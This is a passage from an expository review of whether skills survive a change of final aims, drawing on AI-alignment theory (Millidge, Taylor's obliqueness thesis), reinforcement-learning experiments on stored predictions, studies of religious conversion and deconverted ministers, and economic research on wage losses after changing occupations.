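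- **Time to think should not be enough.** New judgement has to grow from new experience, so some mistakes should persist when people reason slowly with good information.
- **Arithmetic should survive.** Aristotle's geometer gives researchers a useful check. If converts also get worse at sums, the likelier explanation is distress, illness or lack of sleep.

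## The case that skills carry over in part

Supporters of swappable goals make an exception for stored habits, and supporters of co-shaping still expect a convert to be able to do arithmetic. The partial view starts from these exceptions and treats competence as a set of components. Some components work for any goal, while others contain conclusions or habits of attention that suited the old goal.

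### The price of flexibility

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher with a background in neuroscience, argues that a mind can keep its goals separate from its abilities, but that this takes an enormous amount of computation. In the fully separable design, a world model predicts what each action would lead to, a reward function scores the predictions, and a planner picks the plan with the best score. An engineer could replace any one of these without changing the others. But the system has to plan every step afresh, so many systems that learn from reward use a shortcut. With practice, they learn to go straight from a situation to an action, or to an estimate of how good each action is, though what they have learned may be useless if the reward changes.

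A courier who has delivered meals from one restaurant for ten years might turn left at the bank without thinking, because that was always quickest. If she quits to help people who sleep on the streets, her habitual turns will lead to customers' flats, but she still knows the streets and can work out new routes. She can't work out from memory which doorways stay dry in the rain, because she never had a reason to notice. Millidge describes the same loss in AI systems that learn only from reward. Their picture of the world leaves out whatever did not help them earn that reward, and they can't recover it later.

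Millidge sees full separation of goals and skills as one end of a trade-off, not as the normal case or an ideal. A creature that pursues a few similar goals gains a lot of efficiency by specialising, while one with many goals has more reason to give up some efficiency for flexibility. He places people somewhere in between, but his argument doesn't establish where. He may also overstate how much people fail to learn, since they pick up plenty of facts that never bring them any reward. People switch between seeking food, drink and company every day, so they need a mind that can handle changes among familiar wants. A religious conversion is much rarer, so there is less reason to expect the mind to be ready for it.

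### Where old values might remain

Thane Ruthenis, who had earlier argued that unpredictable dangers favour general search, tried to combine a general planner with shard theory's many learned values. An argument, a sermon or a threat can change people's conduct overnight, whereas it should change slowly if they acted only on long-established values. A prisoner of a dystopian regime could also act out values they do not hold. Ruthenis concluded that people also develop a planner to serve their learned values, and that it eventually becomes able to solve almost any kind of problem.

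On this view, planning ability should carry over to a new aim, but so should the old reactions, at least for a while. A football scout who becomes a youth worker may organise good trips from his first week and still lose interest in a boy who can't play. The planner also has to work out what the person wants from a jumble of reactions, many of which make sense only in particular situations. Ruthenis thinks it can get this wrong, which would explain why people adopt neat but flawed ideologies.

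Jessica Taylor, who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies AI risk, doubts that minds divide neatly into goals and skills. In her "obliqueness thesis", she rejects both a strong version of the orthogonality thesis and the idea that all minds come to share the same goals as they become more intelligent. She thinks some parts of the mind fit neither idea, because learning changes them without bringing different minds into agreement.

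One of Taylor's arguments is that people express their values in terms of what they think exists. A change of belief may therefore force a change of aim. A missionary who wants to save souls and then stops believing in souls can't just update his beliefs and keep the aim. He has to decide what comes closest to saving a soul in a world without them, and she doubts there is a satisfactory general method for deciding this.

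She also shows that different mixtures of belief and value can produce the same choices. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 25% chance of rain. Getting wet would cost her 12 points of misery, and carrying an umbrella on a dry day would cost her 2. Her expected losses are:

*without umbrella: 0.25 × 12 = 3; with umbrella: 0.75 × 2 = 1.5*

Bill puts the chance of rain at 40% but minds getting wet only half as much:

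*without umbrella: 0.40 × 6 = 2.4; with umbrella: 0.60 × 2 = 1.2*

Both take the umbrella, and both would leave it at home if carrying it on a dry day meant losing more than 4 points. An observer can't tell from these choices which of them dislikes rain more and which expects it more. Similarly, a convert who gives away his savings may have stopped caring about money, or he may expect the world to end in the spring. Researchers would have to ask him what he believes. Taylor considers this argument weaker than the argument that minds with limited intelligence cannot have the fully consistent beliefs and preferences of an ideal reasoner.

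Taylor's thesis is mainly about how greater intelligence affects values, whereas the human cases concern how a change of values affects ability. It also doesn't specify how large the effect should be. She guessed that intelligence and values are about 3 degrees apart, where 90 would mean independence, but admitted that she wasn't sure what question she was answering with that number. A commenter suggested 60 degrees instead.

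Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, proposes more specifically that values also lie in how people divide up their options before they choose. Her example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha no longer objects to mixing meat and dairy, but when she plans a meal she still asks herself which of the two to have. If she had asked whether she wanted something spicy, she might have chosen a different dinner. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still partly values her old way of life. Someone else might call this a leftover habit of thought and still predict the same choice of dinner.

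Aronowitz thinks such divisions persist because replacing them takes a lot of work. Masha would have to translate what she knows about food into new categories, and that work would be wasted if she later returned to her religion. The argument is plausible, but Aronowitz could not find any test of whether past values survive in this way. She inferred that they do from research on memory, including evidence that people often fail to update what they remember when they learn something new. The closest experiment she cites is about language. French speakers tend to use a new verb when a moving person changes direction, and German speakers often do not. When both groups watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began, the French speakers were more likely to press it at a turn.

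Another of her examples shows how a poor division can defeat a person's aim. Hamza, who cares about birds, is buying windows. He compares single with double glazing and chooses double, which is slightly safer for birds. He knows that a visible coating matters more, but he doesn't sort the windows by coating, so he makes a worse choice than he could have. A recent convert could be in Hamza's position, with the right values and enough knowledge but asking the wrong question. If so, a simple prompt from someone else should immediately improve the convert's performance. A prompt wouldn't help the courier, who never learned about the doorways.

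### Three ways of choosing

Research on learning from reward gives the partial view a more exact form. Suppose that someone has to choose between two rooms and then between two doors in that room. They could do it in at least three ways:

- **Planning afresh.** They think through each room and door, using what they know about the layout and the current rewards. Researchers call this model-based choice.
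- **Storing predictions.** They remember where each choice usually leads and combine this with the current rewards. Researchers call the stored predictions the successor representation.
- **Storing values only.** They remember how good each choice has turned out to be, with no record of why. Researchers call this model-free choice.

For someone who stores predictions, the value of a choice is the sum, over all the places it might lead, of

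*predicted visits × reward*

*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* gives the formal version, in which the predicted visits are those that would follow if the person kept to a given policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. Later visits count for less, though this makes no difference in a two-step example. Because the predictions depend on a policy, those learned while pursuing an old aim describe where the person used to go.

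In the example, the left room has doors L1 and L2, and the right room has doors R1 and R2. The rewards change as follows:

| Door | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 10 | 0 |
| L2 | 0 | 9 |
| R1 | 4 | 5 |
| R2 | 0 | 0 |

Under the old rewards, all three agents learn to go left and take L1. They also learn that R1 is the better door on the right. Then the rewards change, and all three find out each door's new reward before making any new choices.

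The planner compares all four doors, takes L2 and gets 9. The agent with stored predictions still expects going left to end at L1 every time and going right to end at R1. It therefore calculates:

*Left = (1 × 0) + (0 × 9) = 0*

*Right = (1 × 5) + (0 × 0) = 5*

It goes right and gets 5. The agent with stored values still rates L1 at 10 because it can't use the new information about rewards to update its old ratings, so it takes L1 and gets 0.

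The agent with stored predictions has used the new rewards correctly, and if we put it in the left room it would take L2. Its mistake comes a step earlier, when it predicts it would behave there as it always has. A student who has gone to the library for years to revise alone might make the same mistake when he decides he wants company. He expects to sit there in silence as usual, forgets the library's busy café, and joins a club he enjoys less than he would have enjoyed the café.

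Experience could correct the prediction. Suppose each visit to the left room moves the agent's expectation halfway towards what just happened. After one visit to L2, it would expect to end there half the time, so going left would be worth 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, still less than 5. After two visits, it would expect to end there 75% of the time, so going left would be worth 6.75 and it would start doing so. But an agent that always picks the higher value has no reason to make those visits, and could keep choosing the option worth 5.

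Some changes of reward don't cause this problem. If L1 had fallen to 2 and L2 had stayed at 0, the old prediction about the left room would still have been right, and the agent would have been correct to go right for 5. Stored predictions therefore work well for a new goal if it requires the same later steps as the old one, and badly if it requires steps the person used to avoid.

### What people do when rewards or routes change

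In 2017 Momennejad and colleagues published two experiments that tested whether people store such predictions. In the first, 58 people each played 20 games in which they learned two sequences of three pictures, one leading to a larger reward than the other. They then saw only the last two pictures of each sequence. In eight games the final rewards had swapped places, in eight the middle pictures had switched endings, and in four nothing had changed. Finally, the players rated which starting picture they preferred.

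After either kind of change, the starting picture that had been worse became the better one. A pure planner should adjust equally to both changes, and someone with only stored values should adjust to neither. Someone who relied entirely on stored predictions should adjust to the change in rewards but not to the change in routes. The players adjusted to both, but significantly more to the change in rewards. They also took longer to answer after a change in routes, which would make sense if they were planning more.

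People may have found routes harder to learn than rewards. The second experiment checked this with a game about rooms in a castle, in which players chose their own route and earned a bonus. The researchers recruited 115 people online and excluded 27 who had not learned the original game well enough. In one version, they added a large reward to an end room that players previously had reason to avoid. As in the example of the four doors, changing only the rewards changed the best choice in the middle room.

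Players coped less well when a new reward appeared than after a plain change of rewards, but they should have coped about equally well if routes were just harder to learn. The published estimates imply that the odds of switching to the other first choice were about 1.9 times as high after the plain change as after the new reward appeared, and about 2.2 times as high as after a change in the available routes. The odds after a new reward or a route change were still at least ten times those in games where nothing changed. A mixture of fresh planning and stored predictions fitted the results better than either alone.

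Each player made only one test choice in each version of the castle game, so we can learn little from it about how individuals change their approach. Kahn and Daw (2025) followed 100 people through hundreds of choices in *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models*. The players picked one of two islands and then one of the two boats there, hoping for treasure. Between trips, a random boat visited them at home and showed whether it had any. A planner would always choose the better boat on an island, so this news should matter to them mainly when the island's other boat has been doing badly. It should matter to someone who relies on stored predictions mainly if they picked that boat on their last visit. Kahn and Daw found both patterns.

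The chances of treasure sometimes changed without warning. Players put a weight of 0.60 on stored predictions and 0.40 on planning after changes that left the best boat at each island the same, but the weight on stored predictions was 0.34 after changes that made the other boat better. It was lower after the second kind of change for 93 of the 100 players. People evidently plan more when their old routines stop working, so a loss of this kind may shrink once a person notices it.

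Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues tested 38 people in a game about selling gems (*Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks*, 2025). Each of four cities held a different mix of three gems, and the prices at the start of each turn determined which mix was worth most. During training, two of the cities were always best. The test prices then favoured the other two cities, which players had learned to avoid.

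Players still chose one of their two old cities on 69% of test turns. When they did, they took the more profitable one 93% of the time. They could still compare options under a new goal, but they often compared only the options that had served the old one. Players who misremembered the neglected cities more also relied more on the old ones, as we should expect if people learn less about things they have no use for.

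However, the players had little to gain by looking further. At the experiment's prices, choosing the best city on every test turn would have earned an average of 180 game dollars, and choosing the better of the two old cities would have earned 165. Random choice would have earned 77, and the players averaged 147. Reusing old solutions was an easy way to do fairly well, and people might search harder if they lost more by not searching. The players also got no feedback on the test turns, so they could not discover their mistakes.

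Mechanisms other than stored predictions could also explain partial flexibility. *Reward Bases* proposes one that needs less computation and also adapts at once when rewards change. In *The successor representation subserves hierarchical abstraction for goal-directed behavior*, a model with stored predictions best matched how fast people responded, but a model with an explicit hierarchy best matched what they chose. The experiments provide stronger evidence that people carry over some components and not others than they do for any particular explanation of how this happens.

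None of the participants changed their final aims. Those who played for a bonus wanted it throughout, and new gem prices only changed how to earn it. Stored predictions should go out of date in the same way when a conversion changes what a person finds rewarding, but converts also have months or years to relearn. The experiments measured choices over minutes or hours, so they can show what an early loss of skill might look like but not how long it would last.

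### Saying in advance what carries over

The partial view can fit almost any result if its supporters decide afterwards which components were general. If a convert preaches well, they can say that rhetoric carries over, and if he preaches badly, that it depended on his old values. To be worth testing, the view has to sort the components beforehand and say what would restore each one:

| Component | What should happen when the aim changes | What should help |
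|---|---|---|
| General planning | It works for the new aim straight away. | Nothing special, if the person has the facts. |
| Predictions of where choices lead | They help while the new aim needs the same later steps, and mislead when it needs different ones. | Time to plan, or experience of the new steps. |
| Stored values | They pull towards the old aim. | Deliberate correction at first, then practice. |
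| Ways of dividing up options | The person goes on asking the old questions. | A prompt that supplies a better question. |
| Knowledge the old aim never required | It is missing from the start. | Teaching or new experience, but not more thought. |

Predictions can be this specific even for a single behaviour. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a 2026 proposal about autism therapy, predicts how people will respond when a reward loses its appeal, as food does after a meal. Someone who plans should immediately respond less. Someone who relies on stored values should respond less only after experiencing the less attractive reward. Someone who relies on stored predictions should adjust immediately in well-practised sequences, but not in sequences that have recently changed.

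To apply this to human lives, researchers would have to break a job into parts before looking at how anyone performed, as with the separate marks for the warehouse managers. They would still need the managers who changed jobs for the wage as a comparison, because those managers would also lack knowledge that the old work never required.

How much skill carries over should also depend on a person's history. *Generalizing to generalize* describes navigation games in which researchers varied the players' destination independently of the actions that would take them there. People could carry the two kinds of knowledge into a new game together or separately, and they switched between these approaches. If something similar is true outside the laboratory, a bookkeeper who has worked for a brewery, a hospital and a chess club should lose less skill after a conversion than one who has only kept accounts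 for a single political party.

The partial view would be hard to defend if converts lost about the same amount in every component, or lost most in the components that its supporters had called general. It would also be hard to defend if prompts, time to think and teaching all helped equally with every kind of mistake, because its supporters hold that different kinds of mistake have different causes.

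## Do religious converts change their aims, their abilities or both?

Psychologists have studied religious converts for more than a century, mostly by asking about their character, values and happiness. They have rarely tested whether converts kept their skills, so we know more about how conversion affects people's aims than their abilities.

### What conversion changes

*Religious Conversion and Personality Change* (Paloutzian, Richardson and Rambo, 1999) reviewed the research and found that conversion seemed to have minimal effect on the Big Five personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness to experience). But it could profoundly change people's goals, attitudes, behaviour and sense of who they are. This seemed true of both sudden and gradual conversions, and of both new religious movements and traditional religions.

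A new goal in an otherwise unchanged person roughly fits the swappable-goal view, but stable personality traits don't show whether a convert has kept their skills. A conscientious person can be bad at carpentry, for example. The evidence is also limited because most of the research relied on converts' memories or compared different people at a single point in time.

Memory is a particular problem, because people who believe they were lost and are now saved may remember their old selves as worse than they were. *In Search of the Psychological Antecedents and Consequences of Christian Conversion* (Hui, Cheung and colleagues) cites a 2011 study in which converts and their close acquaintances recalled what the converts had been like before conversion. By these accounts, the converts had become more stable, outgoing, agreeable and conscientious.

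Hui and colleagues found no such improvement when they measured people before and after conversion. Over about three years, they surveyed Chinese participants recruited through churches, universities and Facebook advertisements in Hong Kong and Macau. Of 455 people who were not Christians at the start, 46 called themselves Christians at the end. The researchers compared these converts with 92 people who were Christians throughout and 92 who never were, matching the groups for sex, age, education and household income.

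| Measure | What happened among converts | Share of variation in change explained by group |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | Fell, with less change in the other groups | 6.9% |
| Valuing tradition | Rose towards the Christians' level | 5.7% |
| Belief that religion is beneficial | Rose, but stayed below the Christians' level | 4.6% |
| Valuing achievement | Fell more steeply than in the other groups | 4.0% |
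| Anxiety | Fell more sharply than in the other groups | 3.9% |
| Valuing benevolence | Rose, while it fell in the other groups | 3.8% |
| Valuing conformity | Fell | 3.5% |
| Valuing power | Changed little, while it rose among non-believers | 3.5% |
| Big Five traits | No detectable difference from the other groups | – |

The last column shows how much of the variation in people's changes was associated with their group. For example, stress rose for some people and fell for others, and about 7% of that variation was associated with whether they were converts, lifelong non-believers or established Christians. These effects are modest, but the groups diverged on five of the ten values measured, whereas we would expect only 0.5 on average by chance (10 × 0.05).

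The result for tradition is the least secure of the five, because people's answers to the questions meant to measure it were barely consistent with one another. Conformity fell, though the researchers had predicted it would rise. They suggested that joining a minority religion in a secular society takes some willingness to resist social pressure.

Conversion could affect someone's work without changing their skills. A convert who comes to value achievement less may put less effort into a career, while one who becomes less stressed may find it easier to concentrate.

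Hui and colleagues also looked for a selection effect. Personality, values, symptoms of distress and religious friends did not predict who would convert. The one clear predictor was the belief that only one religion is true. People who held it had about 19 times the odds of converting. With only 46 converts, that figure is very uncertain, and the study could easily have missed weaker predictors. The future converts were, however, more anxious at the start than the matched non-believers. People who are unusually anxious at one time tend to be calmer later whatever happens in between, so religion may not explain the whole improvement.

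Bleidorn, Lenhausen and colleagues (2023) studied more converts in *Psychological change before and after religious conversion and deconversion*, using 11 waves of surveys from about 20,000 Dutch adults, including 181 who converted to Christianity and 450 who left it. The converts became slightly less emotionally stable, extraverted and agreeable around the time of conversion, and their well-being did not change. Bleidorn and colleagues concluded that psychological changes were generally small and that people changed mostly in their religious beliefs and practices. This supports Paloutzian and colleagues on traits but gives less reason to expect conversion to profoundly change everything a convert wants.

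The Dutch converts went to more services and prayed more as they approached conversion, but their belief in God did not increase. This makes it harder to compare skills before and after conversion, because someone who joins a church in June may have been living much like a member since the previous autumn. A test in May would then miss any skills already lost.

The people who left Christianity became less agreeable, conscientious and open to experience. An employer could mistake a fall in conscientiousness for a loss of skill, because an accountant who stops checking her figures will make more mistakes even if she understands accounts as well as ever. *Religion and the Development of Character* (Stronge, Bulbulia and colleagues, 2020) also studied personality before and after conversion and deconversion in New Zealand. Personality is easier to include in a large survey than a fair test of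 accounting skill.

Research on people who leave a religion comes a little closer to measuring ability. *The Bielefeld-Based Cross-Cultural Study on Deconversion* used questionnaires to compare 129 leavers with 1,067 members of religious groups in Germany and the United States. The leavers scored higher on openness, autonomy and personal growth. In Germany, but not in the United States, they also scored lower on "environmental mastery", the sense that one can manage everyday life. If losing a religion generally damaged people's competence, we would expect lower scores in both countries. The scores also reflect how competent people feel, which may differ from how competent they are.

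In *Characteristics, predictors and outcomes of religious deconversion*, Chen and Streib assessed 502 people an average of eight years before and eight years after they reported whether they had left their childhood religion. High openness and poor relations with others predicted leaving, so at least some of the differences between leavers and members existed long beforehand. Leavers later had a higher need for cognition, meaning they enjoyed hard thinking more. They may have become better at it through practice, but enjoying it more doesn't show that they did.

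### A new aim or a new means

Many people who leave a religious group stay religious. Of the American leavers in the original Bielefeld study, 66% had joined no new religious organisation, and 36% of those wanted to live without religion, which is only about 24% of all the American leavers. In Germany both percentages were 59%, which gives about 35% of all leavers. Some of the others prayed in private, and some joined stricter groups because their old church had not given them enough moral structure. Someone who changes churches to find firmer rules may have had the same aim throughout.

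Joining a religion can also meet a need that the person has long had. Jack, a Southern Baptist minister interviewed for *Preachers who are not Believers* (Dennett and LaScola, 2010), grew up with violent parents and first went to church with a classmate in high school. He said that the talk of love attracted him because he had been deprived of it at home.

Faulkner (2019), in *The Nature and Rationality of Conversion*, defines conversion more strictly, as a break in someone's whole way of thinking, after which they make judgements that they could not previously have seen to be true or reached by reasoning. In a full conversion, the person also does not choose the change and can no longer make sense of their old way of thinking. If only one of these last two conditions holds, Faulkner calls the change a "revolution". Having a first child can be a revolution, because parents may choose it even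 though it changes what they value in ways they can't foresee.

Faulkner's clearest case is Saul, who was on his way to Damascus to arrest followers of Jesus when a light blinded him and a voice spoke to him. He became Paul and preached the faith he had persecuted. Faulkner thinks Saul and Paul had no cares or motivations in common. If so, his final aims changed completely. But in Acts, Paul later says that he was already zealous for God when he was persecuting Jesus's followers. On that reading, he had always wanted to serve God and had changed his mind about what God wanted.

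Faulkner also discusses the Crow nation, a case he takes from the philosopher Jonathan Lear. Crow warriors showed courage by planting a stick in the ground during battle and refusing to retreat from it, or by striking an enemy with the stick before defeating him. Once the Crow moved to a reservation, none of this was possible. Their chief, Plenty Coups, had dreamed of the chickadee, a bird that learns from others, and he came to see courage as listening and learning what the Crow had to do to keep their lands.

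Faulkner counts the change among the Crow as a conversion because a warrior's old shame at missing a chance to steal Sioux horses could not be revived. Yet the Crow still wanted to be courageous and to survive as a people, so their final aims may have changed less than their idea of how to achieve them. Warriors were no weaker on the reservation, but their fighting skills lost most of their use because the battles had ended.

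Faulkner also borrows an example from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre in which the aim clearly does change. An adult rewards a child with sweets for playing chess and winning. At first, the child has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. Later, he may come to enjoy playing well for its own sake, and then cheating would defeat his purpose. What he learned about forks and pins while playing for sweets is still just as useful, as the swappable-goal view predicts. But he came to love the game by getting better at it, which fits the co-shaping view and resembles the case of Callard's music student.

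A change of beliefs could also make someone's skill harder to use while leaving it intact. Faulkner describes Abel, a new fundamentalist who thinks the Earth is 7,000 years old because the Bible says so. Suppose Abel used to date rocks for a living. He could presumably still follow the laboratory procedure, but he would no longer believe the results, and he might stop noticing when a sample gave a suspiciously high age. To find out whether he had lost the skill, we could pay him to predict the dates that other geologists would report. If he did this as well as before, he would still have the skill but no longer trust the results.

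### A religious programme assigned by chance

People who convert may differ from those who don't, so the best safeguard would be to randomise who becomes more religious. In *Randomizing religion*, Bryan, Choi and Karlan (2020) came close to this in the Philippines by studying an evangelical Protestant programme that taught Christian values and theology to thousands of randomly chosen, very poor households.

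Six months after the programme ended, the households that had received it were more religious and had higher incomes. There was no detectable increase in the total amount they worked, and no clear difference in their consumption, food security or life satisfaction. After thirty months, they were no more intensely religious than the other households, but they were more likely to be Protestant and less likely to be Catholic. There was mixed evidence that they were consuming more.

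People who earned more without working more may have become better at what they did. The researchers' exploratory analysis suggested that grit, or persistence, was a more likely explanation. For example, a market trader who keeps calling out to customers on a slow afternoon may earn more without knowing anything new about selling. If persistence explains the higher income, the programme increased effort, and the result is little evidence about whether skills survive a change of aim.

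The result makes it harder to claim that becoming more religious generally makes people less competent, at least in ways that reduce their earnings. A supporter of co-shaping could reply that most of these people changed their final aims only a little. Moving from Catholic to Protestant is a small change compared with Saul's, and the co-shaping view predicts smaller losses when the new aim is close to the old one.

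An average over all the households could also hide losses among a few of them. Suppose that one household in ten truly came to want different things and lost 20% of its income as a result, while the other nine worked more persistently and gained 5%. The average change would be

*(0.1 × −20%) + (0.9 × 5%) = −2% + 4.5% = +2.5%*

We would see income rise even though every household with a new final aim had done worse. Researchers can't avoid this by picking out the people who changed most, because that would bring back the selection effect that random assignment had removed.

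Households in the programme also had higher incomes than households outside it, but rated their economic position relative to others lower. People can evidently misjudge how well they are doing, and nearly all the evidence about individual converts consists of their own impressions.

### Preachers who stopped believing

Ministers who lose their faith but keep preaching are a useful case because their work stays the same. The philosopher Dennett and the clinical social worker LaScola found five Protestant ministers in the United States who no longer held the beliefs many of their parishioners assumed they held. LaScola interviewed them in confidence while all five were still working.

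Of the five, only Jack and Adam, a worship minister in the conservative Church of Christ, are much help with the question of skill. Rick, a campus minister, had never held traditional beliefs and had entered a seminary partly to avoid being drafted for the Korean War. Wes, a Methodist, became a minister after joking at college that he had prayed his way to atheism. Darryl, a Presbyterian, still believed in God, though not the traditional Christian one.

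Adam entered the ministry to help people reach eternal life and avoid hell. Over twenty years later, he read a book to help him defend Christianity, but found the critics persuasive. He no longer believed what he was singing on Sundays, but he stayed because he needed the pay and feared for his family. He described leading worship as play acting. He still knew what to say and how to pray in public, and he still loved singing.

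Adam's congregation apparently did not know that he had stopped believing, although Quintilian would have expected the pretence to show. This is some evidence that a person can keep a skill after losing the aim it served. However, nobody compared his services with those he had led as a believer. A worship service also follows familiar forms, so a minister can do much of it from habit, and on all three views such habits should survive for a while. Writing a new sermon that persuades people would be a harder test.

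The case of Jack, a minister who lost his belief in God, can't tell us whether goals and skills are separable. He disliked giving sermons because he had to think about what to leave out, but he had avoided them as much as possible throughout his career, so we can't attribute his avoidance to his loss of faith. People told him that his best skill was comforting others. He would sit with a woman whose husband had just died and hold her hand, but he never told her that her husband was in heaven. He still cared about the widow, so if this skill depends on caring about people, the view that goals and skills shape each other would also predict that he kept it. To test whether the skill does depend on caring, we would need a minister who had stopped caring about his parishioners.

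Adam did begin to notice different things. He said he now looked at religion more in a "marketing form", and he saw the hope of an afterlife as one of Christianity's strong selling points. He could have noticed this as a believer, but he might not have thought about it. The co-shaping view predicts such changes in what people notice, although here the change seems to have added to his understanding of the job.

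Wes and Rick used their religious training for aims that many churchgoers would not share. Wes said he sometimes used Christianity "against itself" to lead people towards liberal, democratic values. When Rick led the creed, he introduced it as something earlier generations had said, so that he could recite it without asserting it. This fits the swappable-goal prediction that people can use what they learned for one aim against that aim. However, the two men had little success in changing their congregations' beliefs. Dennett and LaScola thought the men wasted most of their chances by hiding their own views. They may have been able to persuade people but too worried about the consequences to try.

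The researchers interviewed only people still in the job, which creates a selection effect. A minister whose prayers became wooden when he stopped believing might have resigned or been dismissed. In Tufts Magazine's *The Pastor’s Secret*, Dennett said that the next round of interviews would include former clergy, who could at least say whether the work had become harder.

Recordings would be better evidence than interviews. Many churches record their sermons, so researchers could collect some from before and after a minister privately stopped believing. They could also collect sermons given over the same period by ministers of similar age and experience who kept their faith, then ask listeners who knew nothing about the ministers to rate how clear and convincing each sermon was.

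### Leaving a strict community

People who leave ultra-Orthodox Judaism are a less dramatic test of whether abilities change with aims than they first seem. Many of the men studied mainly religious texts at school, with little mathematics or English, and then have to find their way in secular education and work. A man who fails a first-year mathematics course after leaving would probably have failed it while he was still devout, because nobody had taught him the mathematics. His failure therefore doesn't show that his abilities depended on his old way of life.

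As with the warehouse managers, he needs to be compared with someone similar, here an ultra-Orthodox man who had the same schooling and takes the same course to support his family, but keeps his religion. Both might fail mathematics and do well in law, where years of arguing over difficult texts could help. These results would fit the partial view, but they would also fit the other two, since both men have the same gaps and the same training.

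Even this comparison would not be entirely fair, because men who leave may lose their families' help with money and childcare, while those who stay religious keep it. The leavers may also have been more curious to begin with, which would help them catch up, or lonelier, which would not. Chen and Streib found that openness and poor relations with others predict leaving, which suggests that both are possible.

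Adults who join a strict group and later leave it are easier to study in one respect, because they had an education and perhaps a trade before they joined. The Bielefeld researchers called one type of leaver "Barred from Paradise": people who typically joined a strict group when young and left feeling disappointed or deceived, sometimes after decades. Suppose a nurse joins such a group at 25, gives up her job, and returns to nursing at 45. Researchers could allow for ordinary forgetting by comparing her with a nurse who spent the same twenty years at home with her children.

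## How much skill is lost in a change of career

Most people who change jobs keep their final aims, so any skill they seem to lose is lost because the tasks or the setting are new. Subtracting this loss from that of a convert who makes a similar move gives an estimate of how much skill was lost through the change of goals. Economists have measured the losses from changing jobs in detail, mostly through pay, and management researchers have studied a few professions where they could measure the work directly.

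### Skills that belong to tasks

Economists usually divide what people learn at work into general skills, which are useful in any job, and specific skills, which are useless outside one firm or occupation. *How General Is Human Capital?* (Gathmann and Schönberg, 2010) adds a category between the two, task-specific human capital, which is skill at tasks such as repairing, calculating or teaching that many occupations share in different proportions. A carpenter can keep using most of this skill as a cabinet maker, but less of it as a baker.

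To measure how far apart two occupations are, they used German surveys that asked employees which of 19 tasks they did at work. Each occupation then becomes a list of 19 numbers, the shares of its workers who do each task. The comparison uses a standard formula:

*similarity = (sum over all tasks of share in old job × share in new job) ÷ (length of old list × length of new list)*

*distance = 1 − similarity*

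The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The distance between two occupations is 0 if they combine tasks in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no task in common.

An example is easier to follow with three broad groups of tasks instead of 19. These are the shares of workers who do at least some tasks of each kind:

| Occupation | Manual | Analytical | Interactive |
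|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant or bookkeeper | 0.536 | 0.924 | 0.797 |
| Baker | 0.963 | 0.396 | 0.500 |
| Scientist or member of the clergy | 0.414 | 0.848 | 0.897 |

For a bookkeeper who becomes a baker, the top of the formula is

*(0.536 × 0.963) + (0.924 × 0.396) + (0.797 × 0.500) = 1.281*

The two lists have lengths of 1.333 and 1.155, so the similarity is 1.281 ÷ (1.333 × 1.155) = 0.832 and the distance is 0.168. For a bookkeeper who joins the clergy, the same steps give a distance of only 0.009.

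Three task groups are too coarse for real use. The distance between teachers and bakers is about 0.18 with three groups but about 0.52 with all 19 tasks. On the full measure, the longest possible move is from banker to unskilled construction worker (0.939), and one of the shortest is from truck driver to warehouse keeper (about 0.03).

But even the full measure misses a lot that matters in a conversion. The German data put scientists and clergy in a single occupation, so a physicist who became a priest would not be recorded as changing occupation. Teaching chemistry and teaching the catechism also count as the same task. Someone whose new work is close to the old on this measure may still have a great deal to learn.

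### The cost of a longer move

Gathmann and Schönberg combined the task surveys with the job histories of more than 100,000 German workers. They credited people with experience from earlier jobs according to how similar those jobs were to the current one. They estimated that task-specific human capital accounts for up to 52% of overall wage growth.

That is the highest of several estimates. An earlier draft, Gathmann and Schönberg's *How General is Human Capital?* (2008), put the share at 25 to 40% or more, depending on education. In one calculation, skills learned at work raised a university graduate's pay by 36% over ten years. Skill at tasks accounted for about 40% of that increase, general experience for 46%, and skills useful only in that occupation for 14%.

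The draft also estimated how much pay falls when a graduate loses a job after ten years in an occupation. Pay falls by 12.3% if the move to the next job is among the tenth of moves that cover the shortest distance, and by 30.1% if it is among the tenth that cover the longest. These figures are calculated from the estimated value of each kind of experience, so they are predictions for a typical worker. They are somewhat low because they leave out the loss of a job that happened to suit the person.

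Even a move to similar work lowers earnings substantially, mostly because some knowledge is useful in only one occupation. So if a convert moves to very different work and earns 30% less, the whole loss may come from the change of work rather than the change of goal.

People usually avoid moving to distant occupations. German workers' moves had a median distance of 0.38, compared with 0.51 if they had chosen occupations at random in proportion to their size. A religious or political conversion can lead people to take work that they would never have considered for the money. These converts should be compared with the few other workers who moved equally far, who are probably unusual too. Some could find nothing closer, and others may have discovered a talent for the distant job.

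### Missing skills and unused skills

The skill distance between two jobs is the same in both directions, but moving from sales to professional negotiation is harder than moving back, because negotiators need more of the skills that both jobs use. *Skill Mismatch and the Costs of Job Displacement* (Neffke, Nedelkoska and Wiederhold, 2015) replaces the single distance with two measures. Skill shortage is what a worker has to learn for the new job, and skill redundancy is what the new job leaves unused.

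They began with a survey of 20,000 German employees in 263 occupations and condensed the answers to 46 questions into five broad skills. They then estimated how many years of schooling or training it takes to reach a higher level of each skill, which let them compare any two jobs one skill at a time. For example, if a new job needs one more year of analytical skill and half a year less of manual skill than the old one, the shortage is 1 year and the redundancy is 0.5 years.

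Neffke and colleagues used closures and mass layoffs to identify people who had lost their jobs through no fault of their own. They matched 12,160 of these displaced workers with workers of the same sex, education and occupation who had similar pay growth but had kept their jobs. About 25% of the displaced workers changed occupation straight afterwards, compared with fewer than 3% of those who had kept their jobs.

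Displaced workers who found a job in their old occupation earned 11% less at first, and an average of 7.6% less over the following fifteen years. For those who changed occupation, the figures were 40% and 15.6%. But the results varied greatly with the kind of change:

| Kind of move | Most common example | Missing skills | Unused skills | Annual earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More demanding | Salesperson to office clerk | 1.9 years | 0.2 years | Fell by 33% at first and caught up after about seven years |
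| Less demanding | Office clerk to salesperson | 0.2 years | 1.7 years | Fell by 46% at first and had not caught up after fifteen years |
| Demanding in different ways | Office clerk to social worker | 1.6 years | 1.5 years | First drop in between; did not catch up |
| Sideways | Typist to office clerk | 0.4 years | 0.3 years | First drop in between; did not catch up |

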